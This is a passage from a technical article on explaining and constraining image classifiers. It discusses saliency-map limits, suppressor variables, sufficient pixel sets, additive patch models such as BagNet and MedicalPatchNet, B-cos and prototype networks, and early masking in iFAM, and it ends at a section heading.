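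In high dimensions, λ can be far smaller than that. The researchers give an example in which the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, with slightly different radii. The classifier gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer ones. A flat boundary can separate such curved surfaces only within a tiny area. If d is the number of values in each input, a linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must therefore have one of two defects:

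- it is wrong for at least one sixth of the data in its ball, or
- its ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data.

With 21 values per input, the second limit is already one in 3.5 billion, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

Real scans aren't spread over spheres, so this calculation doesn't give λ for a hospital's scans. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue informally that a saliency map fits its own photograph so closely that the rule behind it would hardly work for any other photograph. That seems right, and it would mean that the ball around a scan usually contains no other patient's scan. Their framework covers gradient maps and LIME but excludes SHAP, because SHAP doesn't specify where its scores apply. They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, since collecting more explanations won't help.

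An auditor who can choose the inputs can do much better. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied audits in which the auditor submits inputs and receives a label and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to find out whether changing a certain feature alone can change the label. For any kind of classifier, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the label differs in 1% of all such pairs, about 300 random pairs will include at least one with different labels with 95% probability, however many pixels the images have.

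Whether explanations speed this up depends on their type. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would get a different label. For a linear classifier with weights (3, 0, 4), the change from the original to that input is a multiple of (3, 0, 4), so the auditor learns from one explanation that the second feature has no effect. An anchor explanation gives a set of inputs that share the original's label. In the worst case, these are brighter and darker copies of the original. A linear classifier without a constant term gives all such copies the same label, so the auditor learns nothing new. In experiments, typical anchors were more useful than this worst case.

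Yadav and colleagues assume that the company answers truthfully. Their efficient methods apply to linear classifiers and decision trees, not deep networks, so an image classifier leaves only the random pairs, which don't use explanations.

### A region can matter without containing evidence

Even an honest and exact heatmap can mislead a reader about where the evidence is. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this with two variables, following an argument that Haufe and colleagues made in 2014. Let z be 1 for a tumour and −1 for no tumour, and let η be a random disturbance that has nothing to do with the disease. The classifier sees

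x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

We can think of x₁ as the brightness of a spot, x₂ as the brightness of the background, and η as the scanner's exposure setting. The background contains no information about the tumour, so a classifier given only x₂ could do no better than chance. But the classifier f = x₁ − x₂ is always right, because subtracting the background removes the effect of the exposure setting. So x₂ is a suppressor variable, like the surroundings of the darkened centre in the planted-cue experiments.

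For a healthy patient with an exposure of 3, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, so the output is −1, which is correct. If we set the background to 0, the output becomes 2 and the diagnosis flips to "tumour". The classifier therefore relies on the background by the definition used throughout, and a faithful heatmap should mark it. A doctor who sees the background highlighted may still conclude that it shows signs of disease.

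The suppressor can even be the region the heatmap highlights most strongly. If the exposure affects the background half as much as the spot, so that x₂ = η/2, the perfect classifier is x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is then twice as large in magnitude for the background as for the spot.

Wilming and colleagues say a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. By that standard, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations fail, because each can give the suppressor a nonzero score. Removal tests also fail, because removing the background makes the classifier worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data of this kind. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) extends this criticism to layer-wise relevance propagation,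 because its scores reduce to the weights in a linear model.

Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, the linear activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output over many inputs. In the example, the output equals z, which is unrelated to η, so x₂ gets zero. But this map leaves blank a region whose change would flip the diagnosis. It shows where the data contain information about the label, while a gradient map shows what the classifier's output responds to. Both maps can be correct, but no single map can show both things, because it would have to give the background both a high score and a score of zero. Gradient maps are wrong here under the statistical definition, but calling them wrong is misleading, because the error lies in reading them as maps of the disease.

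### Fifty pixels are enough

Another approach is to list the pixels that are enough for a decision, which might seem easier to interpret than a heatmap. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) produced such lists for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. Their program replaced pixels with an average colour one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. They looked for a small set of remaining pixels for which the network still gave the original class a probability of at least 99%.

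On average, these sets contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. A person couldn't recognise anything in the scattered dots. Three types of network classified the 5% versions as accurately as the full photographs, and were slightly more confident about them. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence where a person sees nothing meaningful. Networks trained to resist adversarial images had the same problem. Misclassified images often had even smaller sufficient sets.

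A second network usually couldn't classify images from the pixels selected using the first. One ResNet-18 was 94.8% accurate on images reduced to its own selected 5% of pixels. Another ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate on those reduced images, where guessing would give 10%. So these pixels reveal more about a particular network than about what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

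Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the 5% versions, and these networks lost little accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. They conclude that the dots contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. That may be true, but the first network determined which pixels were kept, so the arrangement of those pixels may itself have revealed the first network's answer to the new one, like the bird-shaped holes in retraining tests.

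An image also rarely has only one minimal sufficient set. The picture with two ladybugs has two, one for each insect, and a program that stops at the first misses the other. Which set the program finds can depend on an arbitrary detail of its code. For one network in the CIFAR-10 study, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties.

### Explanations with a guarantee

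Logic-based explanations offer a much stronger form of sufficiency. A set of pixels S guarantees the label of image x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every possible image x′ that matches x on S

This covers every way of filling in the other pixels, so nobody has to choose a replacement colour. It is easy to check for a tumour detector in which brighter pixels can never count against a tumour. We set all the other pixels to black and run the detector once. If it still answers "tumour", it will give the same answer however those pixels are filled in.

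Image classifiers don't have this property. Restoring more of the original picture can change the label, as it did when the ladybug was relabeled a newt. Trying every filling is infeasible, since even ten grey pixels with 256 levels each have about 10²⁴ combinations. Kelly and Chockler therefore consider logic-based methods unsuitable for image classifiers and propose causal explanations instead. They prove that the two are equivalent in a setting where each pixel either keeps its value or takes a replacement value, so the guarantee covers masked versions of the photograph, not every possible image.

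Their work builds on a program called ReX, which divides the image into four parts and tests the classifier with every combination of parts masked. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient alone gets a responsibility of 1, while each part in a smallest sufficient group of five gets 1/5. ReX splits the responsible parts further and repeats the process from other random divisions. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* says that it then builds an approximately minimal sufficient set by greedily selecting pixels in order of responsibility.

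The program tests the final set on the classifier, so we know the set is sufficient with that replacement value. It may not be the smallest, because, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes, finding the smallest set exactly is intractable. The paper also acknowledges the familiar problem that virtually all the masked test images are unlike the training data.

Computing all of Kelly and Chockler's explanations for a ResNet-50 took about six seconds per image on average. These include complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary, and a stricter kind that must also reproduce the original confidence. For the photograph of the washbasin, the stricter explanation had to include 82% of the image, which gives the reader little idea of where to look.

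As with other masking methods, the result depends on the replacement value. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the program to brain scans, cites a study in which replacing pixels with zero gave explanations of tumour scans that closely matched outlines drawn by a person. That agreement doesn't show that the classifier treats zero as "healthy".

When a classifier's answer is "no tumour", there is no detected tumour to mask. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead search for a small edit that changes the answer to "tumour". Their program finds a similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and takes pixel values from that scan's causal explanation. It then gradually shifts a small patch of the original scan towards those values until the label changes. The edit doesn't have to look like a real tumour. If a medically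 meaningless smudge changes the label, the developers learn that the classifier can mistake such a smudge for a tumour, which a heatmap of the original scan couldn't have shown.

### What one number per region leaves out

Suppose a picture has six regions, each with a ladybug, and a classifier outputs 1 if it sees at least k ladybugs and 0 otherwise. The regions are interchangeable, so Shapley values give each of them 1/6, and the heatmap is the same for every k. The cases k = 1 and k = 6 are the max and min classifiers with more regions. With k = 3, any three regions are a minimal sufficient set, so there are 20 such sets. Any other method that treats interchangeable regions alike would also give a map of one uniform colour.

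If an image has n regions, they can be visible or masked in 2ⁿ combinations, and the classifier may respond differently to each. For the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer, that is about 10⁵⁹ combinations, but the heatmap has only 196 numbers. Any method that gives one score per region must leave out most of this information, even if it computes each score perfectly. A suppressor variable poses a similar problem for every map, because the output depends on a region that contains no evidence, and one colour can't show both facts.

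The other limits are narrower. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to complete and linear methods, and only when someone uses them to predict the effect of changes that the baseline comparison didn't measure. Auditing is difficult because the auditor's view of the classifier is restricted, so better access can remove the difficulty. Methods that mask pixels or compare the image with a baseline depend on the replacement value. The plain gradient doesn't, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes.

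The counting argument does not apply if the classifier's output is a constant plus a separate term for each region. Masking a region then removes its term and affects nothing else. For six regions, the constant and six numbers are enough to calculate the output for all 64 combinations, so a heatmap could describe the effect of masking completely.

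## Can a classifier give exact scores to separate regions?

A classifier can give each region an exact score if it processes the regions separately and then adds up the results. Its output is a constant plus one term per region, so one number per region is enough to explain it. These terms make up the heatmap, which nobody has to estimate afterwards.

To build such a classifier, we cut the image into n patches, run the same network g on each patch, and average the patch logits:

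f(x) = (1/n) · [g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)]

Suppose four patches have logits 3, −1, 0 and 2. Their average is 4/4 = 1. The first patch contributes 3/4 = 0.75, the second −0.25, the third 0 and the fourth 0.5.

No patch can influence another patch's score, because g receives only the pixels of the patch it is scoring. Whatever we put in the first patch, the other three logits stay at −1, 0 and 2. If the new content scores −1, the output falls to 0, and the whole change comes from the first term. This holds however complicated g is and however it was trained.

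These scores can also be used to calculate the effect of removing patches, which an ordinary heatmap doesn't show. Suppose a blank patch scores 0 and the classifier predicts "tumour" when the logit is above 0. Blanking the first patch leaves 0.25, so that patch isn't necessary, although it contributes the most. It is sufficient, because it gives 0.75 on its own. Blanking the first and fourth patches together gives −0.25, so the pair is necessary. If a blank patch scored 0.4 instead, blanking the first patch would lower the output by (3 − 0.4)/4 = 0.65 rather than 0.75. The effect still depends on the replacement, but running g once on the replacement is enough to calculate it.

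### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced this design in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 windows in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 windows, which limits the receptive field of each final cell to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. A linear layer turns each cell into class logits, and the network averages these over the image. They called the network a BagNet because it treats a photograph as a bag of small pieces and ignores how they are arranged.

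The arithmetic is the same as in CAM, but each cell depends on a small square instead of most of the photograph. The squares overlap, so neighbouring scores depend on some of the same pixels. But if we edit two regions further apart than the width of a square, the total change in the logit is the sum of the changes from each edit.

In 2019, the BagNet with 33-pixel squares included the right class in its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, an early deep network. The BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

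The maps showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. In one photograph, a BagNet misclassified a cleaver as a green apple, and the strongest patches showed the edges of sliced cucumber. Planted-cue experiments test for shortcuts like these, and here the map gives the actual contribution of the fingers to the score.

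BagNet maps were also useful for other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-scoring patches of 8 × 8 pixels and measured the probability that an ordinary ResNet-50 still gave its leading class. The average was 0.26 to 0.29 when they chose the patches with a BagNet, 0.38 with DeepLIFT and 0.49 with integrated gradients, even though DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had access to the ResNet-50 itself. Brendel and Bethge concluded that ordinary networks use much the same local features. As in other deletion tests, part of the BagNet's advantage may come from the shape of the holes.

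### MedicalPatchNet on chest X-rays

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, applied the simplest form of the design to chest X-rays. They resized each X-ray to 512 × 512 pixels, cut it into an 8 × 8 grid of patches that don't overlap, and ran the same network, EfficientNetV2-S, on each 64 × 64 patch. The classifier averages the 64 logits for each finding and converts the average into a probability. They trained the classifier on 223,414 X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, using only labels for whole images, and compared it with the same type of network trained on uncut X-rays.

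The table gives the average AUC. The ten findings are those for which radiologists also outlined the affected areas in the test images. The third row repeats the comparison with a different network, ConvNeXt, and the last row uses everyday photographs.

| Images | Separate patches | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 10 findings | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Chest X-rays, all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 |
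| Chest X-rays, all 14 labels, ConvNeXt | 0.898 | 0.899 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 0.959 | 0.974 |

For most chest findings, then, cutting up the X-ray barely lowered the AUC. The exception was pneumonia, where the AUC was 0.906 with 256-pixel patches but 0.815 with 64-pixel patches. Only 14 of the 668 test X-rays (about 2%) show pneumonia, so the size of that drop is uncertain. A piece of tube is recognizable even in a small patch, and the AUC for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers stayed between 0.966 and 0.971 at every patch size.

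Wienholt and colleagues describe the gap on everyday photographs as slightly larger, but it looks worse by other measures. At the thresholds they used, the patch classifier detected 64% of the objects present, averaged across classes, and the whole-image network detected 81%.

### Evidence in the relation between patches

Some tasks are impossible for an additive classifier. Suppose an image has an L or an R in each of two distant corners, and the correct answer is "yes" if the letters match. The left patch adds a to the score for L and b for R, and the right patch adds c for L and d for R. The two matching images score a + c and b + d, and the two mismatched images score a + d and b + c. Both pairs sum to a + b + c + d, so the matching images can't both score above a threshold while the mismatched ones both score below it. A diagnosis that depends on whether the left lung looks like the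 right one would pose the same problem.

Additive classifiers can still combine evidence in simpler ways. If each of two cues adds 1, either cue is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, and both are needed to pass a threshold of 1.5. But the rest of the picture can't change how much a cue adds or what it means. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

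Wienholt and colleagues give pulmonary congestion as a medical example, because it often involves both an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. The patch classifier can add up these signs, but the size of the heart can't change how it scores a cloudy area. Larger patches allow more such interactions but make the map coarser. If one patch covers the whole image, MedicalPatchNet becomes an ordinary classifier.

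### Does the exact score fall on the disease?

The researchers compared radiologists' outlines with MedicalPatchNet's maps and with post-hoc maps of the whole-image network. They tested the raw patch logits and a version scaled by the classifier's probability for the finding. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area.

| Map | Hottest point inside the outline | Overlap, including false alarms and misses | Overlap, correct detections only |
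|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.485 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.471 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.052 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.049 | 0.215 |
| Radiologist | 0.814 | – | – |

MedicalPatchNet has the best averages in the first two columns, and Grad-CAM++ has the best in the third. The raw maps' lead in the first column comes from a few findings. The raw maps beat Grad-CAM on only four of the ten, and two of those, pneumothorax and lung lesions, are rare in the test set. The scaled maps beat Grad-CAM on nine.

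Scaling changes the hottest point, which is strange because multiplying a whole map by one positive number can't move its maximum. Smoothing is probably the reason. To avoid a blocky picture, the researchers can shift the X-ray by a few pixels, run the classifier again, and average the resulting maps. Each shifted copy has its own probability, so its map is scaled by a different amount. The smoothed map combines several decisions about slightly different inputs, and only the blocky map from a single run is the exact calculation behind that run's answer.

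Wienholt and colleagues point out that agreement with the outlines doesn't measure faithfulness. If a map is exact, comparing it with the outlines tests the classifier. When the highest-scoring patch of an unsmoothed MedicalPatchNet map misses the lesion, the classifier's strongest single piece of evidence was elsewhere. When a Grad-CAM map misses the lesion, the map might be wrong about what the classifier used.

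One X-ray shows how this can help. The classifier wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and its map traced the patient's chest tube. The other network's three post-hoc maps also highlighted the tube, but less clearly.

The researchers also checked whether the classifier used the margins of the X-rays, where letters and border artefacts tend to appear. They averaged the absolute patch logits over the test images. The largest values formed a lung-shaped area in the centre, and the margins generally contributed much less. This suggests that the classifier relies little on the margins in typical X-rays, but an average could hide a rare shortcut. A marker that adds 5 to a patch's logit in 2% of images raises that patch's average by only 0.1. Finding such cases would require checking individual X-rays for large scores at the edge.

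An exact patch score also doesn't show which feature inside the patch mattered. A cue spread over the whole image, such as compression, still has no single location.

### Adding up features that have already mixed

Several recent classifiers also add up local scores but mix information between regions first. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) replaces the final layers of a convolutional network with a layer that gives every cell its own class score, then averages those scores. In a ResNet-50, this only swaps the order of two linear steps, so the network can compute the same outputs as before, and the map of scores is the one Grad-CAM gives before its ReLU. The replacement changes VGG-16 more, since its original head has several layers.

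For ResNet-50, SoftCAM adds control over the map during training. The map exists while the network learns, so the researchers could penalise large scores and push most cells towards zero. On retinal scans, the penalised network was 99.6% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Of its 15 highest-scoring squares, 86% overlapped with lesions that clinicians had marked, compared with 46% without the penalty and 15% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. The unpenalised map uses essentially the same formula as Grad-CAM, so the rise from 15% to 46% must come from separate training, the missing ReLU or the scoring procedure. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.1% with the penalty.

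SoftCAM's sum is exact over cells but not over regions of the image because, as the researchers acknowledge, both networks have large receptive fields. Their images were about 500 pixels wide, only slightly wider than the receptive field of a ResNet-50 cell, so a score drawn over one lesion may depend on almost anything in the scan.

The Hindered Transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) comes closer to giving exact scores to separate regions. Its patch tokens never exchange information directly. Only an extra token, which produces the logits, collects information from them, and it passes nothing back. Each logit is therefore an exact sum of patch contributions.

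The patches still affect each other through the attention weights, which the softmax function forces to sum to 1. Suppose two patches have equal attention weights of 0.5, and the first has a value of 4, so it contributes 2. If we edit the second patch so that its weight rises to 0.75, the first patch's weight falls to 0.25 and its contribution to 1, although its pixels are unchanged. The deeper layers also merge neighbouring tokens in blocks of 2 × 2. By convention, the map then divides the merged token's score equally among the four patches, without measuring how much each one contributed.

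In *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026), the logit is a weighted sum over the tokens in the last layer of an ordinary transformer. By that layer, every token may contain information from the whole image, so the researchers train a second network to estimate which input patches contributed to each important token. They call the result approximate.

That second step loses the exactness of the first because the final map adds up similarity scores, which don't sum to the logit. It also selects tokens by weights that are the same for every class, so the map is the same for every type of tumour. Part of the training rewards the second network for reproducing the patch directly beneath each token, which it receives as an input. The network could do well on that part by matching each token to the patch beneath it, whether or not the token's information came from there.

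SAP-ViT was more accurate than a standard transformer on all four medical datasets (99.3% compared with 97.3% on brain scans, for example). Its maps had the largest gap between insertion and deletion scores on three of the four, but LIME did better on pneumonia X-rays (0.248 compared with 0.130). The LIME maps were made for the standard transformer, so the differences in these scores could come from the networks as well as the maps.

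### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, obtain an exact sum over pixels without cutting up the image. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its input x by a weight vector w. A B-cos unit gives w a length of 1 and also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle θ between w and x:

output = |cos θ|^(B−1) · (w · x)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. When B is larger, the output is small unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the class.

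For any given input, the factor in front is just a number, so the unit multiplies x by a fixed set of weights. The same is true of every layer, and multiplying all the layers together gives

f(x) = W(x) · x

Each pixel's contribution is its value times its entry in W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graphs, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten similarly, but their weights don't generally resemble the input in this way.

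The weights are written W(x) because they depend on the whole image. Take one unit with B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and two pixels:

| Input | cos θ | First pixel contributes | Second pixel contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.39 |

The first pixel has the same value in both rows, yet its contribution rises from 0.36 to 0.59 when the second pixel changes. Setting the second pixel to zero lowers the output by 1.03, more than the 0.79 the map assigns to that pixel. The map divides up this output correctly, but it doesn't predict how much the output changes when someone covers a region.

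Multiplying pixel values by weights gives black pixels a score of zero. B-cos networks avoid this problem by storing each colour value r together with 1 − r. A black pixel then has three zeros and three ones, so a dog's black nose can receive a score. Böhle and colleagues converted VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet models into B-cos networks and reported ImageNet accuracy similar to that of the originals.

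### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains its answer by pointing to similar examples, such as "this part looks like the beak in that training photograph". It stores a set of feature vectors called prototypes and compares each one with every cell of a deep layer. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, give the score of prototype p as its best match anywhere in the image:

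S(p) = max over all cells of similarity(cell, p)

A linear layer then combines these scores into class logits. Training replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the right class, so the software can show the prototype as the image patch at that position.

The logit is an exact weighted sum of similarity scores, and we know which cell gave the best match. But the displayed patch may not contain what made the cells similar, because each cell's receptive field may cover the whole image. For example, the beak's cell could match because of the sky around both birds. Using a transformer doesn't solve this. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the tokens in one such model needn't contain purely local information. Two cells can also be close in feature space even if their patches don't look alike to a person.

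Another problem with taking the maximum is that it hides the second-best match. If one cell matches a prototype at 0.90 and another at 0.88, the explanation shows only the first. If the two matches come from two ladybugs, covering the first ladybug may lower the score by only 0.02.

Several prototypes can also end up marking the same part because, according to Jia, Wang and colleagues, ordinary training tends to make the features of a class more and more alike. Their method prevents this by forcing the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to each other in feature space. This makes the parts more varied, but it doesn't restrict which pixels a cell can respond to.

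Wienholt and colleagues tested two prototype networks with default settings on the CheXpert X-rays. ProtoPNet had an average AUC of 0.502, no better than guessing, and PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only two of the 14 labels. The researchers suspect that the training methods were a poor fit because they make classes compete for evidence, whereas one X-ray often shows several findings.

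## How can a classifier be prevented from using excluded regions?

Developers can stop a classifier from using part of an image by removing that part before the image reaches the classifier. A network that receives only the lungs can't use a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, whatever it learned in training. Unlike a classifier that adds up separate patch scores, it can still combine information from everything it receives, for example by comparing the left lung with the right. But it doesn't give an exact score for each region, so we know only which regions could have affected the answer.

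### Crops and outlines

The simplest way to exclude a region is a fixed crop, which keeps the same rectangle of every image. The developer chooses the rectangle once for all patients, so the classifier can't learn anything about a patient from its position. Cropping the margins of chest X-rays would remove most of the letters and tokens there, but not a chest tube in the middle of the image or traces of compression, which occur throughout the image.

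Organ segmentation fits the boundary of the retained region to each patient. A separately trained network outlines the lungs, software blanks everything else, and the classifier learns from what remains. This removes more of the irrelevant image area than a rectangle does, but the outline can be wrong, and the errors may be related to the disease. If pneumonia has turned the bottom of a lung white, the segmentation network may misclassify that area as tissue outside the lung and remove the evidence of disease.

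*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) applied the same idea to photographs, using a segmentation network to separate objects from their backgrounds. It compared two ways of using the resulting outlines, early masking and late masking.

### Early and late masking

Let x₁ to x_N be the patches of an image, and let sᵢ be 1 if we keep patch i and 0 if we exclude it. Late masking runs the network on the whole image and then discards the features at the excluded positions. Early masking discards the patches first. If z is the summary from which the last layer computes the logits, then

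late: z = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · hᵢ(x₁, …, x_N)

early: z = h(s₁x₁, …, s_Nx_N)

In the first formula, every feature hᵢ depends on all the patches, so setting s₂ to 0 removes h₂ but not the influence of patch x₂ on the other features.

Suppose a bird patch has the value 2, the water patch beside it has the value 3, and a layer adds half of each patch to its neighbour. The bird's feature is then 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Late masking discards the water's feature and keeps the 3.5. If we replace the water with land, which has the value −3, the bird's feature falls to 0.5, even though the mask excluded that patch both times. With early masking, the bird's feature is 2 in both cases.

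A soft mask, which uses values between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1, lets information from the excluded region through even if developers apply it early. For example, multiplying the background by 0.02 changes bright snow from 1 to 0.02 and dark forest from 0.2 to 0.004. Both look black to a person, but a weight of 50 in the first layer restores the original difference. The mask has to be exactly 0 throughout a region to exclude it completely.

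*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compares early and late masking in transformers that learned 200 bird species from ordinary photographs and then had to recognise the same birds on artificial backgrounds. Without a mask, a fully fine-tuned transformer was right 68.4% of the time. With outlines from a segmentation network, accuracy was 74.8% for late masking and 88.8% for early masking. On ordinary photographs, all three scored between 90.7% and 91.6%, so a test on familiar backgrounds would not have revealed the difference.

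### Letting a network choose the region

With a segmentation network, someone must decide in advance which region matters, such as the lungs or the bird. A selector instead learns which regions help the predictor. This design comes from research on text. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained two networks together on beer reviews. The first picked out a few phrases, and the second predicted the rating from those phrases alone.

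Selectors are hard to train because keeping or dropping a phrase is a yes-or-no choice. A small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the derivative is zero and gives training no signal. Lei and colleagues sampled selections and rewarded the ones that worked. In 2020, Sarthak Jain and colleagues avoided training the selector and classifier together. They scored the words with an already trained model, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained a new classifier on those excerpts.

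### How iFAM selects and excludes

Aniraj and colleagues' 2025 model, iFAM, applies the select-then-predict design to vision transformers. Its selector, an earlier model called PDiscoFormer, processes the whole photograph and assigns each token to one of K parts or to the background. It compares the tokens with K learned prototypes that all classes share. The selector learns the parts from the image labels and some general assumptions about what parts look like, so nobody has to label the parts.

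The selector's assignments are soft, so iFAM rounds them, giving each token entirely to its best match. It then merges the K parts into one binary mask. A second transformer, the predictor, receives the original image and this mask. In every self-attention layer, it adds a number Mᵢⱼ to the score that determines how much token i draws on token j:

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if sᵢ = 0 or sⱼ = 0, otherwise 0

Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero. If a token would have attended equally to three tokens, with weights of 1/3 each, excluding the third gives weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The block applies from the first layer on, so no kept token receives information from an excluded one. Developers don't have to choose a colour to paint over the excluded patches.

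Rounding would normally stop the training signal, so iFAM uses the straight-through trick. The predictor computes its answer with the rounded mask, but training calculates derivatives as if the mask were soft:

mask value = rounded + soft − constant copy of soft

If the soft value is 0.7, the mask value is 1 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1. Backpropagation treats the rounded value, 1, and the subtracted copy of 0.7 as constants, so the mask value has the same derivative as the soft value. The selector can therefore learn from the predictor's mistakes, even though each prediction uses a binary mask.

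### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can label most training images correctly from the background alone. In MetaShift, a cat-or-dog task, the training images mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, but all the test animals are indoors. The table gives accuracy in percent for all test images and for the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land. The automatic outlines come from a general-purpose object finder.

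| Classifier | Waterbirds, all | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, all | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 76.8 |
| True outlines, late | 95.7 | 84.0 | – | – |
| True outlines, early | 99.2 | 97.2 | – | – |
| Automatic outlines, late | 95.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 73.5 |
| Automatic outlines, early | 98.6 | 95.2 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| PDiscoFormer (late), 4 parts | 96.0 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 75.5 |
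| PDiscoFormer (late), 8 parts | 94.2 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 98.7 | 96.4 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| iFAM, 8 parts | 99.0 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |

The rows with true outlines are the clearest evidence for early masking, because the mask is perfect in both. Applying it early instead of late raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.0% to 97.2%. Late masking did worse than using no mask, though the two networks may have been trained differently.

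iFAM's best results reduce the error by about 30% compared with the fine-tuned network without a mask on Waterbirds (97.0% against 95.8%) and PDiscoFormer with eight parts on MetaShift (88.6% against 83.6%). Aniraj and colleagues say that iFAM roughly halves the error, but they compare it with weaker competitors, which scored 94.0% on Waterbirds and 81.0% on MetaShift.

The MetaShift results also depend heavily on the settings. During training, iFAM randomly hides some parts so that the predictor doesn't depend on a single one. With four parts, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% when iFAM hid none, 82.0% when it hid 10%, 88.6% at 30% and 84.3% at 50%. Differences of two or three points on this dataset therefore mean little.

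ImageNet-9 tests how backgrounds affect classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It places cut-out objects on backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower on random-class backgrounds than on same-class ones for iFAM, and 6.0 points lower for a transformer of the same size without a mask. The smallest drop among the other models was 3.6 points, for a larger transformer.

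iFAM's predictor can't see excluded tokens, so the remaining 2.4 points must come through the mask. Either the mask kept some of the background, or it changed when the background changed. The masks were certainly imperfect. On the 200 bird species with artificial backgrounds, the eight-part model's masks had an overlap of only 0.69 with the true outlines of the birds.

### Removing a part after training

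The sharp drop for iFAM with eight parts on MetaShift occurred because one part mostly covered indoor objects, which tended to appear with cats in the training images. When the researchers removed this part from the masks, without retraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7%. This was the best result from removing each of the eight parts in turn, and removing any of the others made no difference or did harm.

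They also removed tokens unusually far from their part's prototype, since these often belonged to unfamiliar background objects. Together, the two corrections raised accuracy to 83.0%. The same corrections improved PDiscoFormer, which masks late, by about one point. We would expect this if the other features still contained information about the removed part.

A dataset of X-rays with collapsed lungs gave a similar result. Many of the positive images show chest tubes, so the researchers also measured the AUC on images without tubes. PDiscoFormer scored 0.467, about the same as guessing, and a fine-tuned network without a mask scored 0.543. iFAM scored 0.659, and 0.690 after both corrections. The part they removed covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often run but collapsed lungs rarely show. The correction lowered the AUC on all images from 0.921 to 0.911, presumably because tubes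 help on typical images.

A person might also notice heat on the tubes in an ordinary classifier's heatmap, but would have to retrain the classifier to correct the problem. With iFAM, they can exclude a part that contains tubes, and the predictor no longer receives that part's tokens. Tubes in the remaining parts can still affect the answer.

### Replacing the background with noise

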